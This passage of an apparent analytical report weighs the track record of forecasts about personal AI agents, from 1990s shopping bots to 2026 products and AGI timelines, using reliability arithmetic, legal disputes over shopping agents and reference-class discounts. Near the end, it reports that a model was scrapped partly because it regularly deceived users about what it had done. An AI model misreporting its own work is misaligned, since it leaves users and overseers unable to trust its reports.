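3. Shared vocabulary: both programs have to mean the same thing by "first leg", which is a stage of a journey to an airline and may be something else to another program.
4. Old systems: the airline's database is older than the agent and was never meant to talk to it. Somebody has to rewrite the database, add code to it, or put a translator in front of it.
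5. Planning: the flight and the hotel come before local transport, and the taxi has to meet the train.
6. Monitoring: after booking, the agent has to watch for strikes, storms and traffic, judge whether they threaten the trip, and change the plan.

Researchers already had good planning methods, many from before 1994, and they kept publishing on planning. Nwana and Ndumu found few papers on shared vocabulary and very little on discovery in an open network. A research group could avoid both problems in a demonstration by writing the directory, vocabulary and translators itself for the few services it planned to show.

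Even finding information was harder for agents than it looked. In *The Social Life of Information* (2000), Brown and Duguid described asking Sherlock, a search agent that came with Macintosh computers, to find the word "knobot". It quickly returned 51 results, but ten were duplicates and another 11 led to a single document that was missing from the computer supposed to hold it.

Suppose the trip needs four bookings: a train, a flight, a hotel and a car. Each booking has to get through discovery, communication, vocabulary and old systems, which makes 16 steps, and planning and monitoring bring the total to 18. If every step works with probability p, and one failure spoils the trip, then

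**chance of success = p^18**

| Each step works | One booking (4 steps) | Whole trip (18 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 66% | 15% |
| 95% | 81% | 40% |
| 99% | 96% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

If each step an agent takes works 95% of the time, a demonstration of a single booking, with about four steps, will succeed about four times in five. A whole trip, with about 18 steps, will succeed only about two times in five. For the whole trip to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work 99.7% of the time, and that improvement is much less exciting to watch than the first demonstration.

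Some obstacles never show up in a demonstration. OASIS, a system of agents for air-traffic control, reached field tests at Sydney airport, but according to Nwana and Ndumu, the experiment ended partly because of old systems and politics.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives too pessimistic a result for an agent that notices its own mistakes. If the agent catches every failed step and retries it once, with the same 95% chance of success, the whole trip succeeds 96% of the time instead of 40%. If it catches only half of the failures, the figure is 62%. Language-model agents can try again after an error message, which is one reason they got further than their predecessors. But some mistakes, such as booking a hotel for the wrong night, produce no error message.

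Brown and Duguid repeat a joke that computer scientists count "1, 2, 3, one million", jumping from a few cases to a great many. Readers can check a new forecast for the same jump by looking at its evidence. A video, or a success rate for single steps, is weak evidence of when a product will be ready. The useful figure is the share of whole errands that the agent completes without help on websites its builder doesn't control. Nielsen estimates that a new kind of interface usually takes 20 to 30 years to go from a working research demonstration to general use. He bases that range on interfaces that eventually succeeded, so it excludes demonstrations that never reached general use.

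### Expecting the world to tidy its data first

Nielsen uses the term "schema fallacy" for the belief that computers can act intelligently only on information that people have first structured. He found it in both papers he audited. The 1993 paper cited the lack of standards for exchanging data between programs as the obstacle. The 1996 paper proposed that documents carry standard labels, such as author, topic and importance. Neither contains the phrase "machine learning", and Nielsen thinks this omission explains most of his 30-year error in timing.

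Most people in the field believed that agents would need structured data, and the Semantic Web depended on that belief. It was reasonable, because every program that worked at the time did need such data. But the people who would have had to label the data were not the people who would benefit. Nwana and Ndumu asked their readers to imagine getting the car industry to agree on standard definitions for something as simple as selling cars. A manufacturer that took part would have paid for the labelling and made its cars easier to compare with its competitors'.

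The solution was to train models on enormous amounts of unlabelled text. Such a model can turn a document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can then detect that two shops are describing the same kind of shoe, even if neither shop has labelled anything and there is no standard definition of "shoe".

Standards were still useful, though. Nielsen points to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to tools and data, which Anthropic released in late 2024 and companies across the industry adopted within a year. The Semantic Web's standards spread much less, despite having much more time. This is probably because models that could use the protocol's connections already existed by 2024, so companies benefited as soon as they adopted it.

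The word "once" in a new forecast can mark a condition that other organizations must meet, as in "once shops publish their stock in a standard format" or "once clinics open their calendars to agents." Readers can test such a forecast by counting the organizations that would have to act and asking what each would gain by acting before agents are common. If they would gain nothing, the predicted date is probably too early, however good the technology is.

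### Expecting shops to let agents in

Forecasters often assumed that a shop would welcome any program that brought it a customer, but some online shops blocked BargainFinder, a price comparison program from 1995. Crowston and MacInnes explain in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* that the program took the title and artist of a music CD and retrieved the price from several shops.

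Shops that sell the same CD can still differ in other ways, which a list of prices doesn't show. *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey from the late 1990s, predicted that agents would also compare shops by warranty, delivery time and reputation, but prices were the easiest thing to collect. Waldfogel and Chen (2003), in *Does Information Undermine Brand*, found that people who started using price comparison sites cut their shopping at branded retailers by about a tenth. Their data covered the online shopping of more than 30,000 households over 13 months in 1998 and 1999.

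Amazon has had the same dispute over language-model agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when the assistant was at work. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Amazon was also developing its own tools, including one called "Buy For Me". Perplexity replied that easier shopping would mean more sales, and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion for the previous year, about a tenth of its total, and advertisers gain little from an agent that goes straight to the right product.

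In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court threw the order out on August 4. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The law against computer fraud applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's, so the court held that the shopper accesses the site, using the assistant as a tool.

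Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter their systems (summarized in MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10. In its August opinion, the court had warned that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

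The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a "new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left other kinds of claim open (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and on September 21 it went back to the lower court with an amended complaint against Perplexity based on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The evening before, it had started blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The ruling may not help Muse much, because Muse runs its browser in Meta's cloud rather than on the shopper's computer. A court could decide that this makes Meta the one accessing the site.

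Amazon also has a reasonable argument. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Both claims about login details could be true, since Meta keeps the details in a separate store, where the agent can use them without reading them.

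The best reason to think shops will give way is that many of them gain from agents. If one shop is cheapest for jazz and another for opera, comparison sends customers to both. In an experiment with two online wine merchants, easier comparison made people more sensitive to price only for the wines that both merchants sold, so a shop with unusual goods is unlikely to lose much from comparison. Tesco and John Lewis have chosen to work with OpenAI. The resistance comes mainly from companies large enough to do without the extra customers, and a personal agent is much less useful if it cannot use the largest shop.

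Anyone assessing a new forecast should therefore ask who would lose money if it came true, and whether they could prevent it. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists three questions that were still open in September: what rules for agents the large platforms might accept, who would pay whom for a sale, and how much demand there was among shoppers.

### Leaving out the cost of trust

An agent can complete every errand on its list and still not be worth using. What its owner gains is

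**time saved = time by hand − time to instruct − time to check − (share that goes wrong × time to put it right)**

Forecasters in the 1990s usually counted only the time people would save by not doing a task themselves, and left out the time spent instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Suppose ordering shoes by hand takes 15 minutes, instructing the agent takes two, checking its choice takes three, and returning a wrong pair takes an hour. The owner saves an average of seven minutes per order if one order in 20 goes wrong, breaks even at one in six, and loses two minutes at one in five. If a mistake set the owner back ten hours instead of one, as a wrongly booked non-refundable flight might, the agent would have to go wrong less than once in 60 errands to save any time.

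John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought the forecasts had a deeper problem than timing. They admired agents but objected to treating shopping and negotiating as information processing. They quoted the 1995 forecast, which they took to be for 2005, that a quarter of users would let agents anticipate their needs. They saw predictions of that sort as partly reasonable forecasting and partly "technological evangelism."

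They argue that buying and negotiating are social acts. The anthropologist Jean Lave studied people in supermarkets. The shoppers arrived with a list and afterwards talked about lowest prices and best buys, much as a program might, but while shopping they kept changing their minds about what they wanted. If people find out what they want by shopping, they cannot tell an agent beforehand. In negotiations, people also give up points they could win, because they will have to deal with each other again. Programs in experiments at IBM and MIT had no such limit, and the result was severe price wars.

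Delegation also depends on discretion, and a good human assistant sometimes disobeys instructions. Brown and Duguid mention online share orders that computers executed exactly as instructed when there were too few buyers or sellers, where a sensible broker would have waited. Giving the program more freedom creates another problem, which they call accountability without control: the owner has to answer for decisions he can neither see nor understand. The owner also can't be sure whose interests the agent serves. American Airlines' SABRE system, for example, appeared to list all available flights but covertly favoured American's own.

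Better technology alone did not remove these problems. David Chaum's company DigiCash had excellent encryption for small, private payments over the internet, the kind that Hermans expected agents to need, but it filed for bankruptcy in November 1998. Brown and Duguid concluded that a payment system also needs institutions that can confirm who has the right to use a digital key and cancel that right.

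Much everyday buying is not social in any important sense, though. Nobody negotiates over printer ink, and few people discover new preferences while reordering it. Brown and Duguid themselves observe that people learned to deposit their pay in a machine because they trusted the bank behind it. The designers of Muse seem to have sought trust in a similar way, by giving it a single-use payment card and adding the Sentinel, which checks Muse's actions. These measures limit the damage from a mistake, but they do not reduce the amount of checking the owner has to do.

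Nielsen admits he was wrong in 1996, when he and Gentner treated people's distrust of agents as a temporary result of primitive software. He now considers distrust the central problem in designing agents. A new forecast makes the same mistake if it estimates the hours an agent will save its owner but not the hours the owner will spend checking its work, or if it doesn't say who pays when the agent buys the wrong shoes.

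### Forgetting what people would use instead

Forecasters compared agents with the tools of their own day. In 1994 these were brochures, telephone calls and crude searches, which were easy to improve on. But an agent has to compete with the tools available when it arrives. Suppose arranging a holiday took five hours by telephone and would take half an hour with an agent. The agent would save four and a half hours. If travel websites meanwhile cut the job to one hour, the agent would save only half an hour, one-ninth as much.

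The shopping agent Jango shows how this happened. It came from Etzioni and Weld, who had built the Softbot, and was made by Netbot, a company that the search site Excite bought in October 1997. That December, Tweney reported that Jango would now run on Excite's own computers as a shopping search. A visitor could type in a singer's name and get prices from a range of music shops. This was quick and useful, but the visitor still had to choose a shop and buy the record. Most people were satisfied with searching this way for the next quarter of a century.

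Nielsen's table of computer generations has the same flaw. A new generation began around 1996, as he predicted, but it consisted of the web and later the touchscreen, so people kept using computers by pointing at things for another 27 years. He also predicted in a 1996 paper that information would come to people without their having to look for it. It came through the social media feed, about a decade before useful AI, and the feed's owners chose what to show to suit their own goals. Mark Weiser's forecast was better here, since he argued in 1992 that computers could make errands easy without anybody delegating them.

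The substitutes may also have helped agents develop. Muse can buy shoes because shops spent 25 years putting their stock, prices and checkouts online for human customers. Without those websites, a language model that could operate a browser would have had no online shops to buy from. Feeds and apps also created new chores, such as managing dozens of accounts and passwords, that people might be glad to hand over. No forecaster of the 1990s seems to have foreseen both that the substitutes would reduce demand for agents in the short run and that they might later make better agents possible.

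A forecast is suspect if it compares the agents of 2030 with the websites of 2026. It should compare them with the cheapest partial solution that somebody could build in the same years, perhaps a shop's own app with a good chat window.

### Putting a new name on old software

Calling ordinary software an agent makes forecasts look more successful than they are, which encourages more forecasts. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu complained of "too much 're-labelling' of old concepts" by researchers, and found that many commercial agents only sent queries to several search engines at once.

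Nwana and Ndumu also identified a subtler version of the problem, in which the goal changed but the name stayed the same. In 1994 Maes had proposed agents that would watch a user work in a spreadsheet or an operating system, learn shortcuts, and suggest better ways of working. Nwana and Ndumu thought nobody had shown this to work even in a demonstration. Researchers had quietly replaced it with an easier idea, a program that starts with a profile of its user and recommends films or CDs on the web. That idea worked, and its success could easily have been counted as a success for the original proposal.

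Companies began relabeling existing software as agents again when language models arrived. In June 2025 Gartner warned of this "agent washing" of chatbots, assistants and office automation. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. The number is a rough judgment, and Gartner earns money by advising companies on which software to buy, so a confusing market is good for its business. Gartner's earlier forecast that agents would "facilitate" 40% of mobile interactions by 2020 came true only if predictive keyboards count as agents.

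Renaming a program an "agent" is not always dishonest, because software often improves gradually. A mail program that starts by sorting messages and ends up answering them never passes an obvious point at which it becomes an agent. The simplest test of a forecast is to replace the word "agent" with "program". If the forecast then no longer specifies which tasks the owner hands over, it can't be checked.

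### Forecasters with something to sell

Predicting an early date attracts customers, investors and staff, who have usually committed their money or time before the date passes. In the 1990s, a company's owners could also profit by selling it before its forecasts were tested, even if the agents it promised never arrived. Nwana and Ndumu wrote in 1999 that most start-ups selling personal and information agents were still losing money, and that nobody could say who would make money from agents or how. Yet larger companies had bought Firefly and Jango, and AgentSoft had changed hands twice. Nwana and Ndumu recommended founding a company partly because it would force researchers to face real problems, and partly because a lucky founder might get rich from a buyout.

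Forecasters with something to sell did not clearly score worse, however. Predictions by companies and executives came true on time more often than those by researchers and writers, although the numbers are small and AT&T's success was a forecast about opening its own network. The scores are no evidence that academics were more careful. Researchers need grants and attention, and several of them forecast products based on their own prototypes. Sceptics can have interests too, and Shneiderman was promoting a rival kind of interface when he debated Maes.

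People with a stake in a product also know more about it than outsiders do, so ignoring them would be a mistake. But they know much more about whether it works in the laboratory than about whether shops will cooperate or customers will change their habits, and their forecasts deserve least weight on those last two subjects. It helps to find out what forecasters lose by being wrong, and whether they have ever published a list of their earlier misses, as Nielsen and Cotra have.

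### The sceptics' error

The sceptics noticed most of these problems at the time, but they mistook a problem that nobody knew how to solve for one that software could not solve. "Judgment and discretion are not features of software," Brown and Duguid wrote. They argued that people acquire both through social life, and that programs do not take part in it.

The forecasters were right that nobody can write instructions that cover every case, even for a fairly simple errand, but they wrongly assumed that a program could only ever follow such instructions. Language models learned from an enormous written record of people asking, refusing, apologizing and changing their minds, and they can often work out what someone wants from a badly worded request. When a Dot prepares an invoice that its owner has forgotten and then waits for permission to send it, most people would call this discretion if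 a human assistant did it. A Dot has less discretion than a good human assistant, and may not have acquired it in the same way.

Nwana and Ndumu made a milder version of the mistake. They were right that the lack of a shared vocabulary was the main obstacle, and they never said it was permanent, but the only solution they considered was agreeing on definitions. Nielsen uses the term "mechanism switcheroo" for this pattern, in which a forecast can be right about the outcome but wrong about every means of reaching it. Telescript's impressive demonstration and later failure were therefore both poor grounds for predicting whether shopping agents would arrive.

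The sceptics gave better practical advice than the enthusiasts for about 25 years. A company that read Brown and Duguid in 2000 and decided not to build a negotiating agent saved its money. Nielsen and Gentner worded their doubt more carefully in 1996, when they wrote that a computer able to hold a normal conversation would remain science fiction "for some time yet". That was true for 26 years, and their wording allowed for it to change. Others can check a forecast that no agent will book a family holiday unsupervised by 2030, but a sceptic who says that software can never do it has to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

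## How much to discount a forecast made today

Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but similar past forecasts give a rough idea of how likely it is to come true on time and how late it might be. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes judgment to decide exactly what is being predicted and which past forecasts are similar.

### The procedure

1. Split the forecast into as many as four claims: that software will be able to do a task (ability), that ordinary people will be able to get the software (product), that a certain share of people or spending will go through it (routine use), and that it will work and make money in a particular way (form).
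2. Choose a reference class for each claim, meaning the past forecasts that most resemble it.
3. Multiply the years the forecaster allowed by the median lag ratio of that class.
4. Estimate the chance of being on time from the number of past forecasts in the class that were.
5. Adjust for what has changed since then, and write down how much and why.

If k of the n past forecasts in a class were on time, the formulas for steps 3 and 4 are:

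**likely year = year of forecast + years allowed × median lag ratio**

**chance of being on time = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

The second formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It matters most when the record is short or one-sided. None of the 16 forecasts of routine use that have fallen due came true on time, but putting the chance at zero would be overconfident. The formula gives 1 ÷ 18, or 6%. It assumes that the forecasts are independent, but those 16 came from nine people and organizations. Counting each source once gives 1 ÷ 11, or 9%.

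| Claim | Past forecasts on time | Chance of being on time | Multiply the years allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5 of 8 | 60% | 1 or less |
| Product | 4 of 17 | 26% | at least 2.3 |
| Routine use | 0 of 16 | 6% | at least 3.7 |

The multipliers for products and routine use are minimums, because both classes include unresolved forecasts. The survival method gives a multiplier of 6 for products but no median for routine use, because the share of routine-use forecasts still unmet never falls below about 82%. For forecasts of ten years or more, a multiplier of about 2.3 is a better guess, even for routine use.

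The ability class combines three forecasts about language-model agents with five forecasts of 2025 test scores from the survey that Epoch AI helped review. Actual scores met or exceeded the median forecast on four of the five tests. On Cybench, which tests how well models can break into computer systems, the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

A trend line is a useful check on any forecast of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Individually, they did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the formula either.

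For predictions about the form agents will take, this report gives an expected score instead of a date. The undated visions of agents scored 0.65 on average, and they were right more often about what agents would do than about how they would do it. A forecast's account of how the software will work is therefore its least reliable part.

For step 5, the seven forecasts since 2023 that have fallen due make a more recent class. Two were on time, which gives a chance of 33%, and their median lag ratio is about 1.7. A reader can combine the two records by giving the recent one a weight w between 0 and 1:

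**adjusted chance = w × recent chance + (1 − w) × class chance**

The weight expresses how confident the reader is that the older forecasts no longer apply.

### A tenth of online shopping by 2030

Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (December 8, 2025) estimates that "agentic shoppers" could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030. The bank considers a 10% share likely and a 20% share optimistic. Two consultancies made larger forecasts for the same year. Bain's *2030 Forecast* estimates $300 billion to $500 billion, and *The agentic commerce opportunity*, a McKinsey report by Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025), puts the American figure at up to $1 trillion.

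| Forecast for 2030 | American sales | Share of online sales | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190–385 billion | 10–20% | Spending by AI shopping assistants, not defined further |
| Bain | $300–500 billion | 15–25% | Purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete |
| Schumacher and colleagues | $900 billion–1 trillion | not given | Retail revenue that agents "orchestrate" |

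Morgan Stanley's and Bain's forecasts both imply total online sales of about $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion, so McKinsey's figure would equal roughly half of all online shopping. The firms probably disagree more about which purchases to count than about the future. McKinsey's word "orchestrate" could cover anything from placing an order to suggesting a brand, and its follow-up, *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, uses the equally loose word "mediate".

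Morgan Stanley's forecast is the easiest to test. Muse already meets the forecast's claims about ability and product. The remaining claim is about routine use, measured in dollars, within five years. The multiplier of 3.7 extends those five years to 18.5, which puts the 10% share in about 2044 or later. The recent ratio of 1.7 puts it in about 2034. A reasonable range is therefore 2034 to the mid-2040s, though it may take longer or never happen.

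The class chance of being on time is 6%. Giving the recent record a weight of a quarter raises it:

**0.25 × 33% + 0.75 × 6% ≈ 13%**

Starting from 9% instead gives 15%, so the chance is about one in seven.

If each user let an agent spend $2,000 a year, the forecast of $190 billion would require 95 million users, more than a third of American adults. Muse had 11 million accounts in the United States and Canada in November. Even if all of them already spent that much, that number would have to grow by about 70% a year for four years. Plenty of free apps have grown faster, so the forecast isn't absurd. But if shops with 40% of online sales kept agents out, as Amazon is trying to do, agents would need 17% of the sales at all other shops to meet the forecast.

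Schumacher and colleagues argue that agents will spread faster than online shopping did. In 1999 about 100 million people were online, just under 2% of the world's population. In 2025 about 5.6 billion were, and agents can use the websites that shops have already built. This is a good argument that products will spread quickly, and Muse supports it, but it is a weaker argument that people's habits will change as quickly. The Echo reached tens of millions of homes without making voice shopping a habit.

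The McKinsey report also overstates what 2025 models could do. It says "Claude 4.5" had extended METR's time horizon to more than 30 human hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, late that year, was about five hours.

On the loose reading, by contrast, close to half of the older forecasts of routine use came true on time. Morgan Stanley estimated from a survey that 23% of Americans had bought something "via AI" in the previous month. OpenAI's agent still left the checkout to its user in December 2025, so people must have completed most of these purchases themselves after asking a chatbot. If such purchases count, AI shopping was almost routine before Muse existed. Bain's forecast, which also counts purchases that agents merely influence, has at least as good a chance of coming true as the older ones had.

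Anyone who plans to check these forecasts in 2030 should decide now what counts as a purchase by an agent. A workable rule is to count a purchase only if the agent chose the shop or product and placed the order, whether or not the owner gave final approval.

### An agent for billions of people, someday

At the launch of Dots in September 2026, Sam Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Because he gave no date, the forecast will not have been wrong even if no such product exists in 2050. We also can't estimate its chance of being on time or calculate its lag ratio, which requires dividing by the number of years forecast.

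The event is ambiguous too. A product "for billions" could be one that billions of people are able to use or one that they do use. Suppose Altman had added "by the end of 2030". The two versions would then get very different discounts:

| Version with a deadline of 2030 | Years allowed | Likely year | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers a free agent in most countries | 4 | 2033 to 2035 | 26–33% |
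| Two billion people use it every week | 4 | 2033 to 2041 or later | 6–13% |

The first chance is too low for this case because OpenAI already sells the agent and decides where to offer it. AT&T had similar control over its agent network and opened it on time, though Apple had similar control over Siri and was late. A 50% chance or somewhat higher seems reasonable.

The second version has no comparable support. Two billion is about 180 times the number of Muse accounts in November, so even an agent that started with as many users as Muse had accounts would need to almost quadruple its users every year for four years.

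The price is also uncertain. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI would need a similar source of income to offer an agent for free, and it could take a cut of sales only if shops were willing to pay it.

The journalist Casey Newton, who tested Dots for the newsletter Platformer, estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of effort. That is a large saving, but the work included an insurance broker's form, a bookkeeper's questions and an email to a lawyer, and most of the billions of people in Altman's forecast don't have a bookkeeper. The analyst Benedict Evans called OpenAI's launch messages "rather confused" because they mixed software engineering with wedding planning.

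### Whether the old record still applies

All of these discounts are sound only if the forecasts of the past three decades are a fair guide to the next few years, and there is a serious argument that they aren't. Every forecast of a general agent, whatever its deadline, depended on one invention, the language model. Once language models were good enough, most of the 14 late forecasts came true at almost the same time.

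On this view, the 14 forecasts all depended on one event, the arrival of language models, so they don't count as 14 separate lessons about overconfidence. The median lag ratio measures how far away language models were when people made those forecasts. Now that language models exist, the ratio doesn't show how late today's forecasts will be. Forecasters now also have a working product that improves every few months and figures for how many people use it, both of which Maes and Nwana lacked.

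Even if we discard every forecast made before 2023, the chance of being on time rises only to 33%, and events still take about 1.7 times as long as forecast. Both numbers are uncertain because they come from only seven cases, but those cases give no support to taking new forecasts at face value.

The argument hardly changes the result for products, because the old record already gives 26%, but it matters much more for routine use, where the two records give 6% and 33%. Only one of the seven recent forecasts, however, was about anything like routine use. Altman predicted that agents would change what companies produce, and this came true late, at companies that make agents. Language models also have not removed several old obstacles, including shops that refuse agents and the time it takes to check an agent's work. It is therefore reasonable to give the recent record a weight of about a quarter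 when forecasting consumer habits.

Some evidence supports a higher weight. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd had joined expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. At least one kind of use at work has therefore grown faster than expected, but the figure counts tasks that AI assisted, so it belongs to the loose reading.

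### Forecasts of ability that were too slow

Where forecasts concern what AI can do, the argument that the old record no longer applies is much stronger, because many of the recent ones were wrong in the opposite direction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about three tests of language models and about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

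| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. These technologies need factories, investors and buyers, while a better model is enough to raise a test score. A shopping agent is only loosely comparable to these technologies, but it also depends on other people's money and cooperation.

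Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, which makes the lag ratio

**(2026 − 2024) ÷ (2054 − 2024) ≈ 0.07**

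A second group of experts was only somewhat closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and the most pessimistic quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

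Forecasters kept making this mistake after seeing the evidence of it. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, members predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The expert median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

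Company leaders made a smaller error in the other direction. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. The right correction for a forecast of ability therefore depends on who made it. A reader should move a chief executive's date somewhat later and a typical expert survey's date earlier, at least for tasks with answers that are easy to check.

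Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several models in a row that beat the writer's expectations on software tasks whose results are easy to verify. Unlike a proof or a working program, a family holiday is hard to verify, because nobody knows whether the agent chose well until the family has been on it.

### Timelines to AI that matches human experts

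Readers may want to use the record of personal agents to judge a much larger forecast, that AI will soon match the best human experts. The current dates for this and for related events differ by decades:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
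| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

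The two dates from 2023 both come from the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and they show how much the wording of a question can matter. If machines could do every task better than people, all occupations would presumably be automatable too, yet the dates are 69 years apart. One can't take that gap as an estimate of how long use lags behind ability. The date for machines doing every task better was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

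Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, moved his own date by several years within a few months. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues in four steps:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
2. In three years, AI in mathematics went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours.
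3. AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. It rewards persistence and the combination of known ideas, and an experiment shows whether a new training method works.
4. Automated research would pack so much progress into a year that AI would soon match the best experts in every other field.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly disputes the fourth step. Patel's position requires better AI to repeatedly find much more efficient ways to use the same computers and roughly the same data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives more than 50%.

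The late arrival of shopping agents is poor evidence against Patel's first three steps. AI companies own the computers, write the software and judge the results, so no shop can block their research agents and no household has to change its habits. If an agent wastes a day on a bad experiment, the company loses some computing time, whereas a shopper who gets the wrong shoes has to return them. The ability class of predictions is the right comparison for these steps, and its errors have mostly been on the slow side.

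The older record becomes more relevant at the fourth step, because "every field" includes work that nobody can check quickly, such as running a school or advising a patient. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and says that today's models lack basic learning abilities that a job requires. His forecast depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

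Distrust can slow progress inside a laboratory too, because a company that can't believe its research agents' reports has to spend time checking them, just as the owner of a shopping agent does. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

Full automation depends even more on things other than ability. Employers would have to reorganize their work, and customers would have to accept the results. Lawmakers might require people to stay in charge of some of that work. The consumer record is relevant to this part of the forecast, and it suggests a long delay.

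Erdil allows 14 years for full automation, and Patel allows four for AI that matches every expert. The ratio of 3.5 is close to the multiplier of 3.7 for routine use. This is partly a coincidence, since neither derived a date from such a multiplier. But the two dates are compatible if ability arrives when Patel expects and use follows at its historical pace. The two forecasters disagree directly only over whether AI will surpass every human expert within the next few years.

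Multiplying Patel's four years by the company leaders' ratio of between 1 and 3 gives a range of 2030 to 2038. The range is rough because Patel doesn't run an AI company and the ratio comes from much shorter forecasts. The expert panel's median is much later, at 2050. The panel has repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but its question about general ability is broader, covering 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, with a limit on cost.

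Forecasters' recent accuracy gives little help in choosing between Patel and Erdil. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

The direction in which forecasts are moving is no better a guide. In 2025 forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its forecast again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

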